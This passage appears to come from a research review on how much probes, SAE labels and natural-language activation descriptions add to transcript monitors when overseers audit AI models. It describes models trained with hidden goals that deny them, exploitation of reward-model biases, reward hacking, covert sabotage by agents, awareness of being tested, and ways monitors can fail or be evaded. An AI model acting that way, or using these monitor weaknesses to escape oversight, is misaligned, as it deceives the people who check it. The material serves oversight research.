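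For example, a reviewer might have to judge whether answers are deceptive, in a set where half of them are. An ideal reader would be right 95% of the time with the whole case and 80% with only the explanation. The reviewer is right 70% of the time unaided and, in a trial, 74% with the explanation. An ideal reader who combined the reviewer's unaided verdict with the explanation would be right 85% of the time. The theoretic value is therefore 0.45, the complementary value is 0.25 (of which the explanation supplies 0.15), and the behavioural value is 0.04. The reviewer isn't using most of the useful information that the explanation adds, so training the reviewer would probably help more than writing a longer explanation.

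Like activations, almost all texts are unique, so a table built directly from a sample would overstate R(X). Guo and colleagues group similar texts into clusters and keep only groupings that perform about as well on held-out cases as on the sample. Their ceiling is the best result achievable from the clusters alone, so a reader who sees the full text could in principle exceed it.

They applied the method to a simulated audit. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on ordinary comments. The auditor, Qwen3-14B, had to judge from a prompt, a model's continuation and some SAE feature labels whether that model had been trained on toxic comments.

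| Features shown | Gain in the simulated auditor's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

The potential value of the labels levelled off at three features, where the labels alone supplied about 96% of the theoretical value. The fourth and fifth features added almost nothing for an ideal reader, but including them doubled the measured gain. One explanation is that the extra labels repeated the evidence in a form that Qwen could use more easily. An overseer who chose the number of features by their information content would have stopped at three and lost half of the measured gain.

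The result may not carry over to human auditors. Qwen also wrote the labels, so they may have suited it unusually well. The prompt was about whether the model was toxic or harmful, which isn't quite the same as what it had trained on. The ceiling is also questionable, because features read from the investigated model's activations can contain evidence about its training that its text lacks.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants did this poorly without help, capturing only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlighting the words that mattered most to an AI classifier raised their accuracy by 0.10, compared with 0.07 for highlighting random words. Showing them two similar reviews raised it by 0.08.

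Random highlights contain no information about deception, so most of the benefit of the real highlights may not have depended on which words they marked. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. A trial comparing just real highlights and no highlights would not have revealed this, so an overseer testing SAE labels or NLA descriptions should include a group that receives descriptions of other cases.

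In a second study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people could already tell and changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues point out that a pilot without explanations would have predicted this. A similar pilot would be an easy first step before giving reviewers a new interpretability tool.

### What readers can tell from an NLA description

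NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than specific claims, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading descriptions for their themes and trusting a detail only if it recurs.

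Denamganaï measured how well readers can separate true details from false ones, using published NLAs for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The test used one activation from near the end of each of 96 conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. Each reader had to rank the true account above the false versions.

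The score is the share of rivals ranked below the true account, with ties counting half. Since the wording of the accounts can reveal which one is true, each reader also repeated the test with evidence from the wrong conversation. The score on this second test is the floor, and the gain is (score − floor) / (1 − floor). The table shows the results for Qwen. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account, so that readers cannot succeed by recognising wording.

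| Reader and evidence | Score against accounts of other conversations | Score against close rivals | Floor | Gain | Gain after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge with the transcript | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language-model judge with the NLA description | 0.86 | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own rebuilding model with the description | 0.79 | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
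| Linear probe on the activation | 0.86 | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

Gemma's NLA showed the same gap between recognising a conversation and checking its details. The judge gained about 25% from the descriptions and 100% from the transcripts. It gained 19% when Denamganaï replaced the NLA description with an Activation Oracle's answer, and at most 7% with the tokens from the logit lens.

The test somewhat favors the transcript, because a rival account was kept only if another judge with the transcript had preferred the true one. It also puts the NLAs at a disadvantage, because each reader saw one description of one activation and couldn't look for recurring claims. The probe on the activation also gained little, so some of the detail may have been missing from the activation or hard to extract from it. Even so, an overseer should not rely on a single NLA description for a detail, and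 could look up details like these in the transcript.

Descriptions can add more when the transcript doesn't settle the question. Denamganaï's second experiment used the counterfactual runs that showed whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The hints included a professor's opinion and a piece of grading code that revealed an answer. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, while in the control cases it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The transcripts from both kinds of case look alike, since they contain a hint followed by the hinted answer.

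The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints usually pointed to the right one. A reader who knew the correct answers could therefore score 0.82 on one of the two question sets without knowing anything about the model. To remove this shortcut, Denamganaï also computed a score using only the cases in which every hint was wrong.

Linear probes found evidence of the hint's influence in the activations, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on the two question sets for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Hardly any of this evidence appeared in the text descriptions. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8% over its floor for either model, and none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The descriptions covered the question, its topic and the moment of answering.

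The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled cases of this exact question, whereas an NLA is trained only to make activations easy to rebuild. The comparison was also unfair to the Activation Oracle, which received the generic request "Describe this text." and might have done better if asked about the hint. An overseer who already has a question and some labelled cases should still start with a probe.

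### Why a reconstruction score cannot certify a description

Denamganaï proves that the score used to train NLAs can't detect these failures. Suppose the describing model swaps the words "honest" and "deceptive" in everything it writes, and the rebuilding model swaps them back before rebuilding the activations. The rebuilt activations are the same as before, so the score doesn't change, but a person who reads the descriptions draws the opposite conclusion.

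In general, let D be the describing model, B the rebuilding model, and σ any one-to-one rewriting of texts. Applying σ to each description and undoing it before rebuilding gives

(B ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ D) = B ∘ D.

A reconstruction score depends only on the combined process B ∘ D, so it is the same for every σ. But σ can change whether the words have their ordinary meanings, which affects what a reader learns. Even a perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the descriptions.

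Something similar can happen in training. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one NLA from implausible descriptions and another from ordinary ones. After training, the first explained 68% of the variance and the second 70%, but a judge found only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's.

The relabelling proof applies to readers who take the words at face value, so it does not contradict the reconstruction bound. That bound guarantees that an overseer loses nothing in any decision by using features that allow exact reconstruction, but it assumes that the reader can choose the best decision rule for those features. Such a reader would treat "honest" as evidence of deception and lose nothing from the swap. In Blackwell's terms, the original and swapped descriptions are garblings of each other and so equally useful.

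Labelled cases can help a real reader interpret the descriptions more as the ideal reader would. An overseer who checked the descriptions against a few known lies would notice if two words had been swapped. But if the descriptions were written in an arbitrary code covering every possible text, the overseer couldn't work it out from any practical number of cases.

Descriptions from current NLAs seem to be mostly ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, though a code that consistently swapped two meanings would survive both paraphrase and translation. Denamganaï used Gemma's rebuilding model to judge accounts from Qwen's descriptions, and it did about as well as Qwen's own model. With Gemma's descriptions,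 Gemma's model had a 12-point advantage over Qwen's, but the advantage disappeared when a paraphrase replaced the true account. Private conventions may make some descriptions harder for outsiders to read, but they don't explain why readers of both NLAs struggle with details.

### Audits in which descriptions helped

NLAs did better in the audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, where AI agents could succeed without the target's training data. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Its developers trained it on invented documents about an Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An agent succeeded if it established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases.

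In a typical success with an NLA, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions across the answer, and found that they labelled the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. SAEs did not reliably help. Their features identified chocolate in recipes but not the idea that connected the biases.

The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may have drawn on what its weights retained from the Oxford documents as well as on the activations. This can help an auditor, but it means the result doesn't show how much information the activations contained. The choice of layer also mattered, because NLAs trained at a later layer described particular biases without mentioning reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, a query such as "reward model" usually found the Oxford paper almost immediately, and the NLA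 added nothing.

Themes matter more than details in this kind of audit. The agent needs one good idea, which it can then test by questioning the model, and a false detail wastes only a query. NLAs helped in the same way when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before anything in the answer revealed it. This led the researchers to search for training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they found some.

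NLAs also picked up signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the descriptions indicated such recognition. The rate exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Making the tests more realistic generally lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged. On a blackmail test, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own words, probably because the sampled tokens missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing tests, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is in one.

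### When better information makes a reader worse off

The more informative of two descriptions could lead to worse decisions, even if it is accurate and readable. A theorem in Mark Whitmeyer's *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* implies that this can happen to almost any reader who systematically departs from Bayes' rule.

One of his examples can be read as a choice about a model that has a 50% chance of being misaligned. Withdrawing the model gains 20 points if it is misaligned and loses 30 if it isn't, while leaving it in service scores 0, so withdrawing it is worthwhile when the probability of misalignment exceeds 60%. A cautious reader moves only halfway from the prior to the correct belief.

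| Report | Reading | How often | Correct belief | Cautious reader's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Clear | 1/3 | 0% | 25% |
| Brief | Suspicious | 2/3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| Detailed | Clear | 1/3 | 0% | 25% |
| Detailed | Mildly suspicious | 1/3 | 62.5% | 56.25% |
| Detailed | Very suspicious | 1/3 | 87.5% | 68.75% |

The detailed report contains all the information in the brief one, since merging its two suspicious readings reproduces the brief report. A Bayesian reader averages 5 points with either report. The cautious reader also averages 5 with the brief report but only 4.58 with the detailed one, because a "mildly suspicious" reading no longer moves that reader past 60%.

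The general argument uses a plot of the payoff a reader actually earns against the correct belief. Better information spreads the correct beliefs farther apart, and if the curve is convex in every decision, this can never lower the average payoff. A Bayesian reader's curve is always convex because it is the highest of several straight lines, one for each action. The cautious reader's curve isn't convex, because it stays at 0 until the correct belief reaches 70% and then jumps to 5, and a convex curve can't jump partway along.

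Overreacting to a report is more dangerous than underreacting. Suppose a report justifies raising a belief only to 56.25%, but a reader doubles the change and raises it to 62.5%. This reader withdraws the model and loses 1.875 points on average, but would have lost nothing by ignoring the report. Readers who underreact in the way described above never do worse with a report than without one, whereas the losses from overreaction can be arbitrarily large if the stakes are high enough. Fluent descriptions full of specific but false claims seem especially likely to cause overreaction.

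Distortion can make better information harmful, but when there are only two states, some kinds of distortion never do. For example, a reader who follows Bayes' rule but never lets a belief go below 5% or above 95% is never worse off with better information, though some improvements will have no effect.

### Whether more revealing tools improve an audit

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether tools that reveal more about a model help an auditing agent reach the right conclusion. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each version on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used one of two methods to discourage it from confessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It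 submitted ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model has the target write user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
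| Changing activations to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. The benchmark did not include NLAs. SAE labels and the logit lens helped little on any type of target, and Activation Oracles helped on some. There were exceptions. For example, one model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAE labels and 14 with an Activation Oracle. The labels drew attention to AI governance, and the agent then asked about it.

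An extra tool can make an agent do worse, although an ideal agent would avoid this by ignoring the output when it didn't help. The agent with the honesty tool did much worse because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false confessions. Agents that read Petri's results questioned the target only about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours that ordinary questions would have exposed.

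Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent achieves the "tool-to-agent gap". They found that agents neglected useful tools, in addition to being distracted. One tool had the target continue a passage. When agents had to write the passages themselves, they did not use this tool at all in two thirds of runs. The helper model largely solved this problem by generating varied inputs automatically.

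Agents also failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passed the tests. SAE labels pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that evidence supports a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the hypothesis, and a tool's designers may overlook this because they already know the answer.

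How much a tool helped depended heavily on how the target had acquired its behaviour. On models trained with documents and the weaker method of preventing confessions, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger method, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a future model might come to hide its goals, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of target.

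## Adding internal evidence to the transcript

An overseer nearly always has the transcript already, and often the model's written reasoning too. A probe score or a text description is then worth only what it adds. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define this marginal value for a person who receives advice from an AI system. With T for the transcript and Z for the internal evidence, it is

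v(Z | T) = v(T, Z) − v(T),

where v is the value of information to an ideal user of the evidence in brackets. They prove that the ratio of v(Z | T) to v(Z) can be any number from zero upwards, so the value of a representation on its own is no guide to what it will add.

### How the transcript can reverse a ranking

Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a model is insincere, which in the earlier two-bit example means that what it asserts differs from what it represents as true. The two bits are fair and independent. The transcript shows what the model asserts. Representation A is the output of an insincerity probe that is right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to either bit. Representation B shows what the model represents as true.

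| Internal evidence | Accuracy without the transcript | Accuracy with the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 |

B's readings are equally likely whether or not the model is insincere, so B alone is a garbling of any signal, and A strictly dominates it. But an overseer who also has the transcript T can compare its bit with B's and know whether the model is insincere, while A is no more useful than before. Blackwell's theorem still applies, provided that the overseer compares the pairs (T, A) and (T, B) instead of A and B. The pair (T, B) dominates because it reveals the state.

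Guo and colleagues, who compared the chest X-ray models, also note that two signals can be worthless separately but decisive together. They suggest crediting each signal with its Shapley value, its average contribution over all combinations with the other signals. This splits the total gain of 0.5 equally, giving the transcript and B 0.25 each. The split shares credit fairly, but it understates B's value to an overseer who always has the transcript, because B then adds the full 0.5.

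### Dominance whatever else the overseer knows

An overseer might want a ranking of two signals that no additional evidence could reverse. In *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) show that signal P is at least as valuable as signal Q for every decision, whatever other signal the overseer also has, exactly when every reading of P either reveals the state or determines the reading of Q. They call this condition "reveal-or-refine".

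The condition is enough because the overseer can take the best action if P reveals the state, and otherwise knows Q's reading and can follow whatever rule an overseer with Q would have used.

For signals with finitely many readings, P is at least as useful as Q alongside every other signal only if each reading of P reveals either the state or Q's reading. If some reading of P leaves both open, then two possible cases share that reading but differ in both the state and Q's reading. A third signal could read "unclear" in exactly these two cases and reveal the state in all others. An overseer with Q and the third signal would always know the state, because Q separates the two unclear cases, while an overseer with P and the third signal couldn't tell them apart.

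This is a much stronger requirement than Blackwell dominance. In the running example, signal 2 is a copy of signal 1 with 20% of its readings flipped, so signal 1 dominates it. But signal 1 does not determine signal 2's reading, and neither reading of signal 1 reveals the state. Suppose the overseer also has an extra signal that shows whether signal 2 is wrong in each case. With equal priors, an overseer who combines signal 2 with the extra signal is always right, while one who combines signal 1 with it is still right only 90% of the time.

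Such a helper is far-fetched, because it would have to carry information about the random flips. If the flips are independent of the state and of everything else the overseer sees, signal 1 remains at least as useful as signal 2. The same reasoning applies to a text description sampled from an activation. The activation fails the reveal-or-refine test against the description because it doesn't determine the exact words, but no realistic transcript contains information about the random numbers used to choose them. The activation passes the test against a probe score that is a fixed function of it.

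The probability tables used to test for Blackwell dominance omit how often particular readings of the two signals occur together, so they can't show whether reveal-or-refine holds. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica) shows that if one experiment Blackwell-dominates another, it is possible to build signals with the same tables in which the better signal includes the other's reading. This is not always possible with three or more experiments.

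Limiting the kinds of decisions doesn't relax the condition either. Brooks and colleagues prove that requiring Lehmann's order to hold whatever other signals the overseer has gives the same condition. *Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) extends the result to decisions made over time, such as whether to stop an agent after each of its actions.

Few pairs of separately trained detectors would pass such a test. In practice, the overseer knows what other evidence it has, so it only needs to compare the detectors when each is combined with that evidence.

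### Complements and substitutes

A probe may also gain or lose value when the transcript is available. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, turn this idea into a definition. Let V₁ and V₂ be the best expected payoffs with each signal alone, V₁₂ the payoff with both and V∅ the payoff with neither. The signals are substitutes if, in every decision problem,

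V₁ − V∅ ≥ V₁₂ − V₂,

so that the first signal is worth no more once the second is available. They are complements if the inequality is reversed in every decision problem. An encrypted message and its key are complements, as are the transcript and B. Two advisers who always repeat the same opinion are substitutes.

Börgers and colleagues show that one can test for either relation with an ordinary Blackwell comparison. Rearranged and halved, the inequality becomes

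½V₁ + ½V₂ ≥ ½V₁₂ + ½V∅.

The left side is the payoff from a lottery in which a coin toss decides which of the two signals the overseer sees. The right side is the payoff from a lottery in which the overseer sees both signals or neither. The signals are therefore substitutes exactly when the first lottery dominates the second, and complements when the second dominates the first. For signals with few readings, the linear program for dominance can check both conditions.

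When there are two states and two possible readings per signal, and each signal is informative alone, complements must show "meaning reversal". This means that some reading of each signal raises the probability of a state by itself, but the two readings together lower it. Two deception detectors are unlikely to behave like this, because two alarms are normally more worrying than one. A more promising candidate for a complement is internal evidence that supplies information the transcript lacks, such as what the model represents as true.

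Whether two signals are complements or substitutes usually depends on the decision. Suppose half of all cases are bad, and a transcript monitor and a probe are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors. If both kinds of error count equally, the probe adds nothing to the monitor, as in the earlier example of two readings. Now suppose flagging a bad case gains one point and flagging a harmless one loses four, so the overseer should flag only when the probability that a case is bad exceeds 80%. One alarm raises that probability to 75%, which is not enough, so neither detector has any value alone. Two alarms raise it to 90%, so using both detectors gains about 0.16 points per case on average.

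The calculation changes if the errors are not independent. In the extreme case, the monitor and the probe both respond to the same suspicious phrase and always agree. The probability after two alarms is then only 75%. An overseer who treats the alarms as independent will put the probability at 90%, flag half of all cases and lose an average of 0.125 points per case, whereas an overseer who ignores the probe will lose nothing.

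Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect and study how its effects depend on the overlap between what a person knows and what an AI system reports. If the overlap is small, the person benefits from the report despite double-counting. If it is moderate, a weak system's reports make decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable system helps. If it is large, it is always better for either the person or the system to decide alone. A probe that reads activations from the transcript's own tokens could easily overlap with a transcript monitor, so an overseer should use labelled cases to estimate how often both are wrong on the same case.

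### Measuring the gain

The natural measure of the gain from internal evidence is the performance of the best monitor that has both the transcript and the internal evidence, minus that of the best monitor that has only the transcript. Researchers often simply subtract one detector's score from another's. With A and B, this would give the wrong answer, because B alone performs at chance.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a method that avoids this problem. They train one probe on the baseline and the representation joined into a single vector, and a second probe on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros. With T now standing for a numerical encoding of the transcript, the gain is

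Perf([T; Z]) − Perf([T; 0]).

Z gets no credit for what T already provides, and no penalty for lacking it. If performance is the negative log loss, the difference estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(Z → Y | T) = H_V(Y | T) − H_V(Y | T, Z).

Hewitt and colleagues compared simple subtraction with conditional probing on ELMo, an early language model with two layers that use context. The baseline was the meaning vectors of individual words. Measured by simple subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits about a word's part of speech beyond the baseline, and the second provided 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. The second layer had lost some information about the word itself, which the baseline could supply, but had kept most of what came from context. An overseer who uses simple subtraction to choose a layer to read alongside a transcript could similarly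 underrate a layer for lacking information that the transcript already supplies.

The result still depends on the family of probes. In the insincerity example, B and the transcript together determine the answer, but a linear probe extracts nothing from the two bits, so linear conditional probing would put B's gain at zero. A gain of zero therefore means only that the chosen kind of monitor can't use the evidence.

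The two monitors must also act at the same time. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that the baseline should include everything observable when the probe gives its score. A probe that reads activations halfway through an answer should be compared with a monitor that has read half the answer, since one that has seen only the prompt would be too easy to beat. However, earlier detection can be an advantage in itself, because a judge that needs the completed answer can't stop it from being written. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes probes that often detected reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored) before the model had finished writing.

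### When written reasoning helps a monitor

A model's written reasoning is also additional evidence, and the same approach applies to it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt X and the reasoning R with one that reads only the prompt. They assume that the property of interest, Y, depends on the prompt and the model's final output O, for instance whether the model's code merely games its tests. If δ is the gain in accuracy from the reasoning, then

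0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; R | X)),

with information in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. If the reasoning has only 0.005 nats of information about cheating beyond the prompt, it can't raise accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The bound becomes useless above 0.5 nats, where it exceeds 1.

It isn't enough for the reasoning to predict what the model does. Anwar and colleagues split its information about the output into two parts:

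I(O; R | X) = I(Y; R | X) + I(O; R | Y, X).

The first part concerns the property and the second concerns everything else about the output. Reasoning that only determines which sorting algorithm the model will use contains a lot of information about the code, but perhaps none about whether it cheats. The reasoning must be informative about the output to produce a gain, but this is not enough to guarantee a gain.

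Real monitors fall short of the ideal for two reasons. The information gap is the monitor's error in predicting what the model will do after a given piece of reasoning, and it is large if the reasoning is in a code the monitor can't read. Elicitation error is the monitor's error in judging a given output, for example when it judges cheating to be legitimate because of a plausible excuse. If the two errors, measured by KL divergence, add up to ε, the monitor's accuracy is within √(2ε) of the ideal.

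A monitor that uses the model's own predictions has no information gap. According to Anwar and colleagues, this explains an earlier finding that a model trained to reason in code was its own best monitor. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which are not very good at hiding messages in their reasoning.

The assumption about Y limits what the account covers. If the property depends only on the prompt and the output, an ideal overseer who has both gains nothing from the reasoning. The account therefore applies most directly to a monitor that must act before the output appears, or one that can't judge the output well. It doesn't apply directly to an overseer who has seen the output and wants to know the model's intention. But the bound on accuracy also holds if X stands for the whole transcript and R for a set of activations, so it can limit what a probe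 adds.

### How much of a probe's signal is new

Some of what a probe finds in a model's activations is also available from its output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the highest probability is a simple measure of its confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict how large a model's error would be on each token. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and the size of the activation removed an average of 60.3% of the correlation between the probes' predictions and the error (range 43.8% to 75.8%). In the smallest GPT-2 model, these controls reduced the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. Also controlling for what a small network could learn from the last layer reduced it to 0.14.

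Some models had very little remaining correlation. The Pythia models share training data and most of their training procedure but differ in size and shape. Three of them, all with 24 layers and 16 attention heads, had a remaining correlation of about 0.10, compared with 0.21 to 0.38 for the other six. More powerful probes did not eliminate the difference. In one of the three, the remaining correlation was 0.31 early in training but mostly disappeared later, even as the model's predictions improved. Among models with about three billion parameters, the remaining correlation was 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for Llama 3.2.

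These results show that an overseer can't assume a probe that works on one model will work on another. They are weaker evidence for the claim in the title. No other Pythia model had 24 layers or 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads but kept 0.31 and 0.09, so training must matter too. The probes also predicted token errors rather than deception, so a model with no such signal left might still have clear internal signs of deception.

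The practical benefit is also uncertain. Carmichael applied a probe to question answering and flagged 20% of cases, which caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed. Flagging 20% of cases at random would catch one in five of these errors on average, so this figure alone does not show that the probe is useful.

### Original activations or the model's weights

A probe might outperform a text monitor because the activations record what happened in a particular conversation. Or it might do so because the monitored model's weights are useful for interpreting that model's behaviour, in which case the overseer could get the same benefit by having the model read the transcript again.

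Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They asked models for moral judgements and added a hint about the user's preferred answer. The monitor had to determine whether the hint had changed the model's answer. Each monitor was a small set of weights added to the model and active only after the conversation had ended, so it could read everything the model had computed until then. The researchers trained some monitors on the original computations and others on altered versions of the same conversation. The table gives AUCs for two of the four models.

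| What the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Same text, with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Same text, pasted into one message | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Only the gap between the probabilities of the two answers | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Original conversation, with no training | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The original computations outperformed the best altered version for every model, but by at most 0.014. Most of the performance came from a trained monitor that had the model's weights and the exact text. This fits the earlier argument that an ideal overseer with both could reconstruct the activations.

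The original computations helped more in cases where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint made a difference. Average results can therefore hide a gain where the model's behaviour is most sensitive to wording. The gap in answer probabilities did well overall, but its AUC was up to 0.275 lower in these cases than in the others.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a larger benefit from the model's weights. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to play a new role, the observer, which answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. They checked its answers against what the assistant did. The observer shares the assistant's weights, can read its activations and answers in the third person. The table shows the average AUC on five evaluations, which included tests for flattery, lying under pressure and reward hacking.

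| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer with the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| External model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The researchers take the last two rows as evidence that access to the assistant's internals helps. That is plausible, but both models did worse than an external monitor without that training. The training may have suited them badly, and if so the gap of more than 0.2 exaggerates the benefit of sharing weights. The 0.079 advantage over the external monitor is a better estimate of the practical gain, though it combines the effects of shared weights and special training.

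That advantage disappeared when the methods reasoned before answering and then stated a probability. The observer scored 0.823 and the external monitor 0.822. The researchers suspect that stated probabilities are too coarse to rank cases well. The assistant's transcripts contained no reasoning, so the study does not show what an observer would add to a monitor that reads the assistant's reasoning. The reward-hacking test had only 40 cases.

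Training the observer also made the assistant easier for other methods to monitor. For example, the AUC from asking the assistant directly rose to 0.892. This is useful, but it means the two roles influence each other. The researchers warn that a misaligned assistant might corrupt the observer, and that using the observer's reports to train the assistant could teach it to evade detection.

### Probes against text monitors

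Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* page describes earlier probes for deception in a Llama model. The best results were comparable to those of GPT-4o reading the transcript, although the researchers had put more effort into improving the probes than the text monitor.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on a much larger dataset of 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. They tested the probes on AI agents that were carrying out a task for a user while secretly pursuing another task. On two benchmarks, the best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the steps one agent took after the sabotage began, a probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more than a monitor using the language model Kimi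 K3.

The text monitors were at a disadvantage because they could not see the agent's reasoning or system prompt. Attention can carry information from the system prompt into later activations, so the probes may have had evidence of the agent's instructions that the text monitors lacked. The headline results also excluded some of the strongest commercial models because their providers blocked many of the requests.

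In another of their tests, text monitors cannot tell which of two fine-tuned models is lying. Both models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one denial is true. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same form. A probe distinguished them with an AUC of 0.995. This is the clearest case for internal evidence, since the answer depends on the model's training rather than on what it wrote.

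Even here, a probe may not be the only way to get the evidence. A simpler method is to ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. An overseer who can read those probabilities should include them in the baseline.

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the results of earlier comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed. They cite studies in which probes did at least as well, including Parrack and colleagues (2025), and another in which probes failed to detect hidden goals.

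### Combining the two

These comparisons all test one detector against another, but an overseer who can run both needs to know how well they work together. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that many combinations of a probe and a text monitor outperformed either part alone. The exception, a combination with the very small language model Gemma-3-1B, did much worse than the probe alone. An ideal overseer could have ignored the small model, so the fault lay in how the combination weighted the two scores.

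*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences against jailbreaks, combined a probe with a small text classifier by taking a weighted average of their scores. The combination let through substantially fewer attacks than either part alone and did better than a pair of text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which suggests that the probe was making different mistakes. But the researchers chose the weights on the test set, so the measured gain is probably somewhat too large.

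They also used the probe to decide when to run a classifier that needs more computation. This system was more robust than the small text classifier alone and used only a hundredth of the computation. For many overseers, the main benefit of a probe may be that it shows which transcripts are worth reading, even if it adds little to a monitor that has read the whole transcript.

A combined monitor with a high AUC can still miss many of the cases it is meant to catch. Gao tested monitors that used both activations and observable evidence to detect high-stakes requests and predict refusals. Their AUCs were 0.957 and 0.935, but with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, they caught only 64% and 72% of positive cases. In a test with agents that encountered malicious instructions, a probe with an AUC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 cases in which an agent made an unsafe attempt.

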